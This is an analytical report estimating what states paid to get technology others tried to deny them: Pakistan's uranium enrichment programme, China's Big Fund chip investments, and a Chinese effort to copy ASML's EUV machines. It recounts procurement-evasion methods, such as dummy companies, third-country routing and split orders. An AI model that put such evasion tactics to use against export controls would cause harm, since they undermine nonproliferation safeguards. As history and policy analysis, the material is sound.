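Pakistan was far poorer than the Soviet Union and had little advanced industry, but by the mid-1980s it could enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, or was close to doing so. It used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose designs three European governments were trying to keep secret. Published estimates of the cost range from less than $150 million to $12 billion, partly because they cover different things.

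### Why Pakistan decided to pay

In the 1960s, when Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then a minister, argued for building a nuclear bomb, Pakistan's generals objected that it would take too much money from conventional forces, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Bhutto then took power, and in January 1972 he asked the country's nuclear scientists for a bomb within three years. Perkovich (2006) reports in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that he promised to spare no expense. An estimate of Pakistan's willingness to pay made in 1970 would have been badly wrong two years later.

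Pakistan's scientists first planned to use plutonium, and negotiated with a French company for a plant to extract it from used reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made Bhutto more impatient, but it also led exporting countries to tighten their rules. France began to insist on international inspection of the plant, and in 1978 it cancelled the contract. By then Pakistan was well advanced on a second route, enriching uranium with centrifuges, which Western governments had hardly been watching.

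### Stolen designs and a list of suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO did research for Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The United States had worked with those three governments since 1960 to keep the technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*). But the Dutch authorities had checked Khan's background with little more than a questionnaire, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*.

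In 1974 Khan spent 17 days translating classified German documents at Urenco's plant in Almelo. A Dutch official told Time that Khan used them to compile a complete list of the plant's suppliers. Managers caught him reading papers he had not been assigned and sent him back to Amsterdam. He had meanwhile written to Bhutto offering his services, and moved to Pakistan around the end of 1975. He brought plans for an enrichment plant and, according to one Pakistani account that Perkovich cites, parts of at least one centrifuge.

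Khan always denied stealing the list of suppliers. In a television interview, Aaj News' *Pakistan* (2009), he said he knew which companies made what because he had spent 15 years in Europe. Either way, knowing the suppliers may have been as valuable as having the drawings. Pakistan could buy from companies some of the practical production skills that the Soviet atomic spies had been unable to steal. Khan's letters from 1978, which The Nation obtained, describe a five-day visit by a German team and plans for Japanese specialists to supervise work in Pakistan.

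### A separate organisation

A. Q. Khan spent his first six months as an adviser to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, where he found it almost impossible to get anything done. He threatened to leave, and in 1976 Bhutto gave him an independent project with its own plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Three senior officials formed a board to clear obstacles for him. In a later article, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, Khan wrote that his team began research, the pilot plant and the factory all at once instead of in the usual sequence. General Groves had saved time the same way on the Manhattan Project, with far more money.

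Pakistani scientists and army officers posed as diplomats at the country's missions abroad and bought equipment from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries. Other orders went through agents and dummy companies. A. Q. Khan also tried to recruit Pakistani scientists living overseas. Aziz Khan, an engineer in Canada, turned down a job but agreed to spend his holidays training young engineers at the laboratory, which would have cost the project very little.

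Many of the sellers broke no law, because the goods also had industrial uses and export rules did not cover them. But competition among suppliers caused one of the project's worst setbacks. Khan complained in a letter that a German dealer who had failed to win an order had alerted a British member of parliament. In 1978 the MP asked why the British subsidiary of Emerson Electric, an American company, was selling inverters to Pakistan. Britain used such electrical units in its own enrichment plant.

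### The cost claims

The lowest figure comes from Shahryar Khan, Pakistan's foreign secretary in the early 1990s, who put the cost of Kahuta at less than $150 million. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) takes his remark from Albright and Hibbs's *Pakistan's bomb* (1992). His figure probably covers only the plant, not uranium mining, processing before enrichment or weapon design. His government had also recently lost American aid over the programme and had a reason to make it look small.

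In 2009 A. Q. Khan told Aaj News that his annual budget had been "just $20-25 million", and that the total over 25 years was less than half of 58 billion rupees. In 2012 he said that building a warhead by 1984 had cost at most $250 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Dr Qadeer Khan pays tribute to ZAB for promoting nuclear programme* (2012). His dollar figures are consistent, since nine years at $25 million comes to $225 million. The rupee figure is a much looser limit. Half of 58 billion rupees was worth about $2.9 billion at the exchange rate of the late 1970s, but less than $500 million at the 2001 rate.

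Khan was proud of having built the bomb cheaply, and he was describing his own laboratory, a rival of the atomic energy commission. He also said the money came from off-the-books allocations in development budgets, so other ministries may have paid for things he never counted. In 1975 Bhutto signed a secret note for the Americans promising not to divert urgently needed development resources to a nuclear explosive, provided Pakistan's conventional defence was assured.

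The size of Kahuta's staff gives a rough check on Khan's figure of $25 million a year. The plant later employed 7,000 people, so that budget would have come to less than $3,600 per employee for pay, electricity, construction and imports together. Pakistani wages were low enough to make this possible, but it would have left little for large purchases abroad. The plant also wasted a lot of equipment. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that Pakistan had made 14,000 centrifuges by the time the plant started up, but that only 1,000 were running.

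The $450 million figure comes from a request to Bhutto in February 1975. According to the economist Asim Bashir Khan (2016) in *The Price of Nonconventional Security*, the request covered uranium refining and conversion, a production complex at Dera Ghazi Khan, the centrifuge plant at Kahuta and weapon design. This is the only early figure that covers the whole route to a uranium bomb. But it was a forecast, and the forecast Roosevelt approved for the Manhattan Project was too low by a factor of nearly five.

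Outside estimates are higher. In 1979 Time estimated that a plant like Kahuta could cost at least $500 million, probably based on European or American construction costs. An unnamed Pakistani official put spending on nuclear weapons and missiles at $3.2 billion over 32 years from the early 1970s. The highest estimate, by the columnist Hari Sud, is $12 billion for 1978 to 1989. Asim Khan cites the last two figures and notes that neither comes with supporting data.

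The table converts the claims to 2026 dollars using the US GDP price index. It spreads the first four sums evenly over 1976 to 1984, when Pakistan's economy averaged about $23 billion a year and its defence budget about $1.3 billion. A dollar in 1980, the middle of that period, had the value of about $3.40 in 2026.

| Claim | What it covers | 2026 dollars | Yearly share of GDP | Yearly share of defence budget | Reliability |
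|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $150 million (Shahryar Khan) | Kahuta plant | Under $0.5 billion | Under 0.1% | About 1% | Low: official with a motive to minimise |
| At most $250 million (A. Q. Khan) | Work up to a warhead in 1984 | $0.85 billion | 0.1% | 2% | Fair for his laboratory, low for the whole programme |
| $450 million (1975 request) | Uranium processing, Kahuta, weapon design | $1.5 billion | 0.2% | 4% | Fair: clear scope, but a forecast |
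| At least $500 million (Time) | A plant like Kahuta | $1.7 billion | 0.2% | 4% | Low: outside guess |
| $3.2 billion (Pakistani official) | Weapons and missiles over 32 years | $7–10 billion | 0.3% | 7.8%, by his own count | Fair as an order of magnitude |
| $12 billion (Sud) | Whole programme, 1978–89 | About $31 billion | Over 3% | Over half | Very low |

Sud's estimate would make Pakistan's programme more expensive than the Manhattan Project. The estimate includes $2 billion for the labour of 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years. That is about $18,500 per person per year, around fifty times the average Pakistani income at the time.

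Pakistan probably spent between $450 million and $900 million to reach a first weapon. The lower figure is the 1975 funding request, which covered the right activities. The upper figure multiplies the official's average of $100 million a year for weapons and missiles by the nine years to 1984. In 2026 dollars the range is about $1.5 billion to $3 billion, or 5 to 11 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Pakistan had stolen a working design, paid low wages and received help from China. Centrifuges also use only about a tenth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs, according to *What are the requirements for Pakistan to field an effective "minimum deterrent"* (Jones, 2006). This spending would have taken 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, so the burden may have come close to that of the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

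Later estimates are a poor guide to the cost of that first weapon, because they cover an arsenal of dozens of warheads and several kinds of missile. Jones put the cost in 2006 at the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and probably no more than a tenth of the defence budget. Asim Khan calculated $1.1 billion for 2014–15, including civil nuclear power. Jones also warns against insiders' figures. A South African source put South Africa's nuclear weapons spending at $20 million a year, but counted much of the enrichment as civil spending and left out missiles. Jones thought $100 million to $200 million was more realistic.

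### Blocked shipments and new routes

Between 1976 and 1978 the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a "trigger list" of goods they would export only under international inspection. The list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use but left out inverters and other goods with civilian uses, the kind of goods Pakistan's buyers had been purchasing.

Britain banned inverter exports in the autumn of 1978, too late to stop a shipment to Pakistan. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). That November, Britain and the United States asked the other suppliers to impose similar controls. By August 1981, the United States had made about 300 diplomatic requests to stop particular sales, according to another National Security Archive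 document collection (2011). Switzerland blocked one type of centrifuge part, and France blocked another after 1,000 pieces had gone through. West German officials considered their controls more than adequate and acted only after repeated American requests.

Khan's buyers began to order through Kuwait, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Perkovich adds that they split their orders into smaller components and materials, which customs officers found harder to recognise. They also tried to make what they could no longer buy. The embargo still strained the programme. In the spring of 1979 Khan wrote to Aziz Khan, using "food" as code for supplies: "From everywhere our food is being stopped."

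American officials disagreed about how much the effort to control exports achieved. In January 1979 an intelligence report said that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme, because Pakistan probably had all the critical technology already. In 1981 Richard Williamson, an arms control official, called the campaign "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. He said it aimed to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers by forcing the country to make things it would rather have bought. Williamson was assessing his own agency's work, but he had seen two more years of results.

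The dates allow a rough test of whether export controls delayed the programme. In the same month as that report, American intelligence predicted that Pakistan would test a uranium weapon by 1983, or more probably in 1984. Khan claimed to have enriched uranium to weapons grade by early 1983 and to have had a weapon ready in December 1984. If so, he met the American forecast despite the embargo. But American intelligence later dated the first highly enriched uranium to 1986, and Perkovich dates a rudimentary weapon to 1987, which would make the programme about three years late. Export controls could account for only part of such a delay, since the plant also had serious trouble starting up.

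Western analysts had also focused on the wrong route to a bomb. In an April 1978 study, the CIA judged that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away, but it considered only plutonium. American diplomats spent years persuading France to cancel the reprocessing plant while Khan was importing what he needed for Kahuta.

### What denial added to the bill

No source estimates Pakistan's denial premium, the extra money it spent because other countries restricted sales to it. No government was openly selling enrichment plants for weapons, so the nearest comparison is what Pakistan would have paid if it could have bought the same parts directly from their makers.

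Middlemen were one source of extra cost. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Study Two Plead Guilty in Pakistan Illicit Procurement Case* describes three dealers in a much later scheme who made large profits on some of their purchases. If Pakistan's programme cost $450 million, and half of that was spent abroad at a third above normal prices, the mark-ups would come to about $56 million, or 12 per cent of the total.

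Making parts at home and searching for uranium added to the cost. Sanctions kept Pakistan from importing uranium for weapons, so it relied on poor domestic deposits that yielded around 23 tonnes a year in the 1980s. It continued to look for new deposits "at great expense", according to *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan* (Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, 2009). *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997) gives one of the few published prices, $7.18 million for exploration in three areas in the 1990s. As with Soviet mining, the state would probably have paid for some of this anyway.

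Chinese help lowered Pakistan's spending in ways that no budget records. Khan briefed Chinese officials on the stolen technology in 1976, and Pakistan later helped China to build an enrichment plant. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) explains that China supplied uranium ready for enrichment in return. Mian and his colleagues report that Pakistan also received 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1982, which is six to eleven months of Kahuta's later output by Koch and Topping's estimate of its capacity. China also provided a tested weapon design. Pakistan therefore traded stolen European technology for part of its bomb, and a defender who counted only Pakistan's cash would have underestimated what it could offer.

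The campaign to restrict exports probably added a modest amount to Pakistan's spending, perhaps tens of millions of dollars up to the first weapon, and caused a delay of zero to three years. Pakistan had already obtained the designs and many of the parts before the campaign began, so it could raise the price of only the remaining purchases.

### Aid as part of the price

The United States could also impose costs on Pakistan outside the programme's budget by withholding aid. It stopped development aid in September 1977 because of the French plant, and in October 1978, after France had cancelled the contract, it offered to resume it. The offer consisted of $37 million in development agreements and $40 million in food aid, with another $40 million of food aid under consideration. American officials warned that they would review the relationship if Pakistan was found to be building its own enrichment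 or reprocessing plant. The United States cut off aid again in April 1979 because of Kahuta.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. President Carter offered $400 million in aid. General Zia, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, dismissed the offer as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years, and a second six-year package of about $4 billion followed.

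American officials knew that the purchasing continued. In July 1982 Reagan's envoy told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about it, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The aid continued anyway. According to Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, an arms control official suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome of a smuggling trial to avoid upsetting Pakistan. Khan said that his team could not have built the bomb so early without the Afghan war.

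From the mid-1980s, American law made the aid depend on the president stating each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President Bush declined to do so. The second package had about three years left to run, so Pakistan lost roughly $2 billion in promised aid, eight times what Khan said the first warhead had cost. The real loss was smaller, because some of the aid was in loans and Washington might have cut it anyway once the war was over.

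Lost aid counts towards a state's willingness to pay only to the extent that its leaders expected to lose it when they chose to continue the programme. The 1979 cut-off largely fits, because the Americans had clearly warned Pakistan, which went ahead at the risk of losing up to $117 million, or about five times Khan's annual budget. The $400 million offered in 1980 doesn't count, because Carter was not offering it in exchange for Kahuta. Zia wanted more money and a guarantee against an Indian attack.

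The $2 billion lost in 1990 should be discounted, because Pakistan's leaders may not have expected to lose it. They had received the aid for years while building the bomb, and CIA analysts thought they believed that Washington had accepted the programme. If they saw, say, a one-in-four chance of losing $2 billion, the expected cost was $500 million, which would still equal or exceed most estimates of what the first weapon cost. An attacker budget based only on the programme's accounts could therefore be too low by half or more.

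If foreign governments covered part of the cost, Pakistan's spending overstates what it was prepared to pay from its own resources. In 1979 Time reported suspicions that Libya was paying for Kahuta, and CIA analysts speculated about funds from Libya and other Islamic countries. Pakistan denied that Libya had paid, and nobody has published an amount.

Perkovich argues that no American guarantee or alliance would have persuaded Pakistan to give up the bomb, because its leaders were obsessed with matching India. They were still willing to make smaller concessions. Zia postponed a nuclear test in 1984 because, as Khan put it, "The aid was coming." American and former Pakistani officials also say that Pakistan stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1991, the year after the aid cut-off, although Khan denied that it ever switched to low enrichment. If the officials are right, Pakistan gave up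 little, because Kahuta went on producing low-enriched uranium, and Koch and Topping calculated that Pakistan could use it to make up all the lost output within a year.

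## China's semiconductor investment funds

China has announced the size of its main chip fund each time the fund raised money, whereas Pakistan kept its nuclear spending off the books. The three announced amounts total about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion. This is a poor measure of what China has spent, because shareholders pay in their capital over many years and the state can later sell the stakes bought with it. The total also leaves out much of the help that Chinese chipmakers get from other parts of the state.

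### How the Big Fund works

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, raises money mainly from state shareholders and buys stakes in chip companies, either directly or through smaller funds. The companies don't have to repay the money, and the fund can hold or sell its shares. In the table, the size of each phase comes from Lim (2024), *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, and most details of the first two phases come from Ebrahimi, who writes on Chinese chip policy.

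| Phase | Capital | Main investors | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | 16 shareholders; finance ministry 36% | Chip factories 67%, design 17%, packaging and testing 10%, equipment and materials 6% |
| Two (2019) | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | Finance ministry 11%; state companies and some private ones | Mostly chip factories; equipment and materials 10% |
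| Three (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 19 state investors; six largest state banks 33% | Equipment and materials, advanced packaging, AI chips |
| Total | 686.8 billion yuan ($95.7 billion) | | |

The finance ministry leads the third phase too, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The Standard's figures for the banks' contributions add up to 114 billion yuan.

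The money may pass through several funds before it reaches a factory. The sub-fund Guotou Jixin has 71 billion yuan, almost all of it from phase three (TrendForce, 2025). In September 2025 the toolmaker Piotech disclosed that Guotou Jixin would invest up to 450 million yuan in a Piotech subsidiary. This was the first phase-three deal to become public, 16 months after the government set up phase three.

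### Capital, spending and subsidy

Registered capital is money that investors have promised to pay. China Construction Bank committed 21.5 billion yuan to phase three of the Big Fund but has ten years to pay it. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) says the phase runs until 2039. Li writes in *China's Big Fund Phase 3* that the phase began investing with 160 billion yuan, less than half its nominal size. Phase two had announced only 79 billion yuan of investments by March 2022, about two and a half years after its launch.

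Sources disagree even on the total for the three phases. TrendForce repeats a figure of "more than 620 billion yuan". The Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure* puts phase one at 98.7 billion yuan, 40 billion less than Lim does, which may explain part of the gap between the totals.

Buying shares also differs from spending because the state still owns something afterwards. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Cao (2026) reports that SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary. The state put in no new cash, although someone adding up state support could mistakenly count the deal as $6 billion. The deal valued the shares at about 74 yuan each. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*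 (文, 2026) reports that they traded at 111.72 yuan by 12 November, even after falling by 13 per cent in September and again in October.

The fund has also begun to sell some of its holdings. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* lists five companies in which the fund reduced its stake in 2026 or announced that it would. One is Shanghai Siltronic, a silicon wafer maker. The fund once held 22.86 per cent of the company and planned to cut its remaining 15.49 per cent stake by up to three percentage points.

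The subsidy in such an investment is the return the state gives up. Suppose it invests 100 billion yuan for ten years and earns 4 per cent a year, when a private investor would have demanded 10 per cent for the same risk. The stake grows to 148 billion yuan instead of 259 billion. Discounted at the private investor's rate, the shortfall is equivalent to a gift of 43 billion yuan at the start. If the investment fails completely, the gift is the whole 100 billion. Outsiders would need the Big Fund's returns to calculate its subsidy this way, and the fund has not published a full set.

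Private investors often buy shares in the same companies as the state funds. Ebrahimi estimates that Chinese makers of chip equipment raised $6.27 billion in 2021, of which $3.26 billion came from the central government and state-owned companies. Counting whole funding rounds as state spending would nearly double the estimate of the state's contribution.

### Support from outside the fund

The 2014 policy that created the Big Fund also provided for tax relief, direct financing and regional funds, according to Tiffert's history of Chinese chip policy. State banks lend cheaply, local governments offer land and grants, and cities run their own chip funds. Shanghai increased one of its funds elevenfold to 6 billion yuan, according to DQ India's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*.

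Ebrahimi's figures for equipment makers suggest that the Big Fund's total can leave out most state support. In 2021 the fund provided $0.65 billion of these companies' new capital, other state investors provided $2.61 billion, and grants and tax credits came to $0.87 billion, so the fund supplied about 16 per cent of the state's support. The figures are rough because he estimated the accounts of unlisted companies from those of listed ones. He also found no consistent link between the fund's choices and those of state-owned companies, so the fund does not seem to direct the rest of the state's money.

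Researchers have tried to estimate total state support for Chinese chips. Kennedy's *The Power of Innovation* (2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a figure from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. SIA's earlier *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) gave an estimate extending to 2030. The highest figure comes from a US congressional analysis, which Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023) describes second-hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, works from company accounts. Its *Measuring distortions in international markets* covered 21 large firms around the world, and in June 2026 it published newer data on subsidies as a share of revenue.

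| Source | Period | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and SIA | 2014–23 | $142 billion | Direct support to all parts of the industry |
| SIA, 2021 | 2014–30 | Well over $150 billion | Government investment, including future years |
| US congressional analysis | To 2023 | About $322 billion | Includes announced funds, foreign takeovers and equipment purchases |
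| OECD, 2019 | 2014–18 | Over $50 billion, for 21 firms worldwide | Grants, tax relief, cheap loans and cheap equity |
| OECD, 2026 | 2021–22 | Nearly 10% of Chinese chip firms' revenue | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans, but no equity |

The $142 billion estimate is the most useful because it covers a past period and the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* points out that it ends before phase three of the Big Fund. The congressional figure is the weakest because it includes about $150 billion from an early announcement for the Big Fund, and the first two phases raised only a third of that.

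Measured support is much lower when equity is left out. In the OECD's 2019 study, Chinese firms received 86 per cent of all below-market equity, and total support exceeded 40 per cent of SMIC's revenue, according to TechNode (2019). The OECD's newer ratio for Chinese chip firms, which excludes equity, is over 8 per cent, according to BOFIT (2026), a Finnish central bank institute, although it covers different firms and years. If 8 per cent held for all of China's chip sales in 2025, which came to 1.73 trillion yuan, support other than equity would have been about 139 billion yuan ($20 billion) that year. That is probably too high, because the sales figure is likely to include foreign-owned plants.

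In reply to the OECD, two Chinese economists argued that China's emerging industries grow mainly on profits, cash flow and equity rather than cheap credit, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. This does not settle much for chips, because much of the equity comes from the state. The dispute may also get harder to resolve, because the OECD found that many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants now publish a single total under "other income".

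The $142 billion averages $14 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of China's GDP. It was worth more in terms of what it could buy in China. CSIS's *Red Ink* converts China's 2019 industrial policy spending to dollars at both market and purchasing-power exchange rates, and the purchasing-power total is 64 per cent higher. The same adjustment raises $142 billion to $233 billion, though this overstates the value of the part spent on imported machines.

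### What export controls added

China began this effort before the United States imposed its main controls. Phase one dates from 2014. The US government began pressuring a few Chinese companies in 2018, and phase two followed in October 2019. The United States added SMIC to its trade blacklist in December 2020. The main controls came in October 2022, when Washington restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also required foreign firms that use American technology to comply, including ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The United States blacklisted the memory maker YMTC that December and tightened the rules in late 2023 and late 2024. Phase three, which began in May 2024, is therefore the only phase that China designed with the main controls in place.

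Much of the money is ordinary industrial policy. The chart that lists $142 billion for China also lists $55 billion for South Korea, whose economy is roughly an eighth as large. As a share of GDP, South Korea's total is therefore about three times China's, although nobody was trying to keep chip technology from South Korea. OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support has risen in most regions since 2020, but Chinese firms still receive the most relative to their revenue.

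No source estimates China's denial premium, but the sizes of the fund's phases allow one rough test. Phase two was 1.47 times as large as phase one. At the same rate of growth, phase three would have had 300 billion yuan. It has 344 billion, which is 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) more.

The funds have also shifted toward equipment and materials, where China depends most on foreign suppliers. Phase two put about 10 per cent of its announced investments into these industries. Phase three has allotted 71 billion yuan, or 21 per cent of its capital, to its sub-fund for them. At phase two's share it would have allotted 34 billion, a difference of 37 billion yuan, or about $5 billion.

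The two results are close partly by luck, and both rest on weak assumptions. Early American pressure may have made phase two larger, and China might have favoured toolmakers anyway. The sums are also capital investments, so the state will recover some of the money. Still, the results suggest that the controls account for billions of dollars of the Big Fund's $96 billion, but not most of it. Not every part of the state responded to the controls by spending more. In 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 rules, state investors put $1.78 billion into equipment makers, just over half as much as in 2021. Ebrahimi blames the fall mainly on the cost of pandemic lockdowns.

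A second part of the premium comes from production. Kennedy cites reports that only 20 to 40 per cent of the chips on an SMIC wafer work, against 90 per cent at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. If a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 60 large chips, TSMC would get 54 good ones at $185 each, while SMIC, at a 30 per cent yield, would get 18 at $556 each. The extra $371 matters little for an AI processor that may sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The lost output matters much more, because SMIC needs three times as many wafers to make the same number of chips and cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. Some of the gap also reflects SMIC's inexperience and would exist even without controls.

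The controls have helped Chinese chipmakers in one respect, by increasing demand for their chips. Linghao Bao, an analyst Lim quotes, says the controls made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives". Kennedy calls the industry's progress a direct result of American pressure since 2018. The extra sales offset part of the denial premium for the chipmakers, though their customers may get worse chips.

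### Phase three and the new funds of 2026

Early forecasts were that phase three would pay for large chip factories. By August 2026 the fund had moved away from such factories, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which relays Chinese press reports. Its investments are in equipment and materials, AI chips, and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The deals include investments in AI accelerators, in chips that connect processors in a cluster, and in a maker of the base layers on which packaged chips sit.

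The shift towards memory is less direct. The Piotech subsidiary develops machines for stacking the fast memory that AI processors need, but the memory makers have raised money from other investors. DIGITIMES reported that when YMTC began a $2.9 billion expansion in September 2025, investors from its home province of Hubei took part but the Big Fund did not.

TrendForce gives prices for two of the phase three fund's deals, its investments in Piotech's subsidiary and a chip-design business. Together they come to 750 million yuan, or 0.2 per cent of the fund's capital. The fund must have invested more than this, because other deals are secret or have no published price, but no public evidence shows that it has spent most of its money.

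Other investors are also putting money into chip funds. Chinese officials have called for "patient capital", money that can wait many years for a profit (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). In July 2026 the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). A month earlier, the memory maker CXMT, the e-commerce company Alibaba and the toolmaker AMEC had set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund with a trust company and a Shanghai state fund. CXMT's subsidiary has the largest share, at 30 per cent (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). But phase two of the Big Fund owns 8.73 per cent of CXMT, so adding up the announced funds will count some of the same money twice.

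In September the government published a five-year plan for electronics that puts chips first among its basic industrial tasks. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) says that the plan covers every stage from design software to packaging. The plan aims for 30 trillion yuan of revenue across the whole electronics industry by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now. The new plan and the unspent part of phase three make an end to subsidies unlikely, even if the older phases keep selling their shares. China Policy had suggested earlier in the year that a decade of subsidies was ending.

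### What the money had produced by late 2026

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 34 per cent in a year, and its factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). It could process the equivalent of 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month. SMIC says it ranked second in the world in 2025 among companies that only make chips for others. Kennedy, who includes Samsung, ranks it third, with 6 per cent of the market in mid-2025 against 71 per cent for TSMC.

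Most of that output seems to be older kinds of chip. SMIC earned about $1,008 per wafer, and consumer electronics brought in 41 per cent of its wafer revenue. AI has raised demand, but the examples SMIC's co-chief executive gave were power-control, memory and controller chips, which support AI processors (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

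Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. In 2023 SMIC surprised American officials by making a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. Kennedy doubts that SMIC can go further without EUV lithography, a chip-printing method that only ASML's machines offer and that China is trying to copy. However, Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has a 5-nanometre process with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 per cent. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have moved on to 2 nanometres.

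China's memory makers have moved closer to the leading firms. YMTC can build flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, with more than 232 layers of cells. Kennedy thinks this brings it somewhat closer to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT has made similar progress in working memory. Neither company existed before 2016. The Big Fund's first two phases together own about 23 per cent of YMTC.

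Equipment makers started further behind. Ebrahimi found that the two largest he studied each made less than $200 million in operating profit in 2022, their best year. A Chinese analyst quoted by People's Daily Online says that domestic alternatives now exist for many products but perform less well. He lists lithography machines, design software and high-end materials or components among the industry's weak points, but says the largest technology gaps are in manufacturing advanced chips.

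These weaknesses combine in AI processors. In March 2026 Kennedy put Nvidia's share of the world market at over 90 per cent. Huawei's chips were less powerful than Nvidia's. Alibaba's chip subsidiary had produced 100,000 processors in 2025. Chinese designers cannot use TSMC, so they compete for the same limited capacity at SMIC and other domestic plants. Chinese companies have filled part of the gap with smuggled chips and rented foreign computers.

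China's national export figures look better than this because they include chips that foreign companies make or package there. Exports reached $202 billion in 2025, up 27 per cent, but companies headquartered in China had only 4.5 per cent of world chip sales. Kennedy concludes that China's chip policy has failed at the leading edge, though it disrupts the world market. A Chinese industry source told him that the two countries' industries were once beyond comparison and that China now trails by a measurable number of months or years. Both views can be right, since SMIC has improved a great deal but TSMC has advanced too.

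Keeping up will also take repeated spending. SMIC wrote off $946 million of its assets, mostly plant and equipment, in the third quarter. At that rate, it would write off about $3.8 billion a year. By comparison, the first two phases of the Big Fund raised $48 billion for the whole industry over a decade.

### Waste and corruption

Some of the money produced nothing. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker backed by the Wuhan city government, began building in 2018 and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers. It closed in June 2021 without having produced any chips for sale, after fraud had left it badly short of money. The Big Fund's total does not include this loss, because the city was the backer.

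In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the fund's general manager and the head of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the company head with bribery in March 2024, and China Policy reports that both were still awaiting trial in 2026. Lee writes in *China's Big Fund 3.0* that the fund also made poor investment choices in its second phase.

The government reacted by tightening control. It limited phase three to state investors and made a former industry ministry official its president. Two months after the bribery charge, it registered phase three with more capital than the first two phases combined. A defender would therefore be unwise to assume that early waste will make a state abandon a goal that its leaders rank as highly as China's leaders rank chips.

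## China's copy of a banned chipmaking machine

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, so a secret state project in Shenzhen is trying to build one. Its engineers take apart equipment made by the Dutch company ASML, with help from former ASML employees. The project resembles an attack on a governed AI chip more closely than the bomb programmes do, because the state is studying physical samples of hardware that others want to keep from it.

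### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to the company history *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma that emits the light. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

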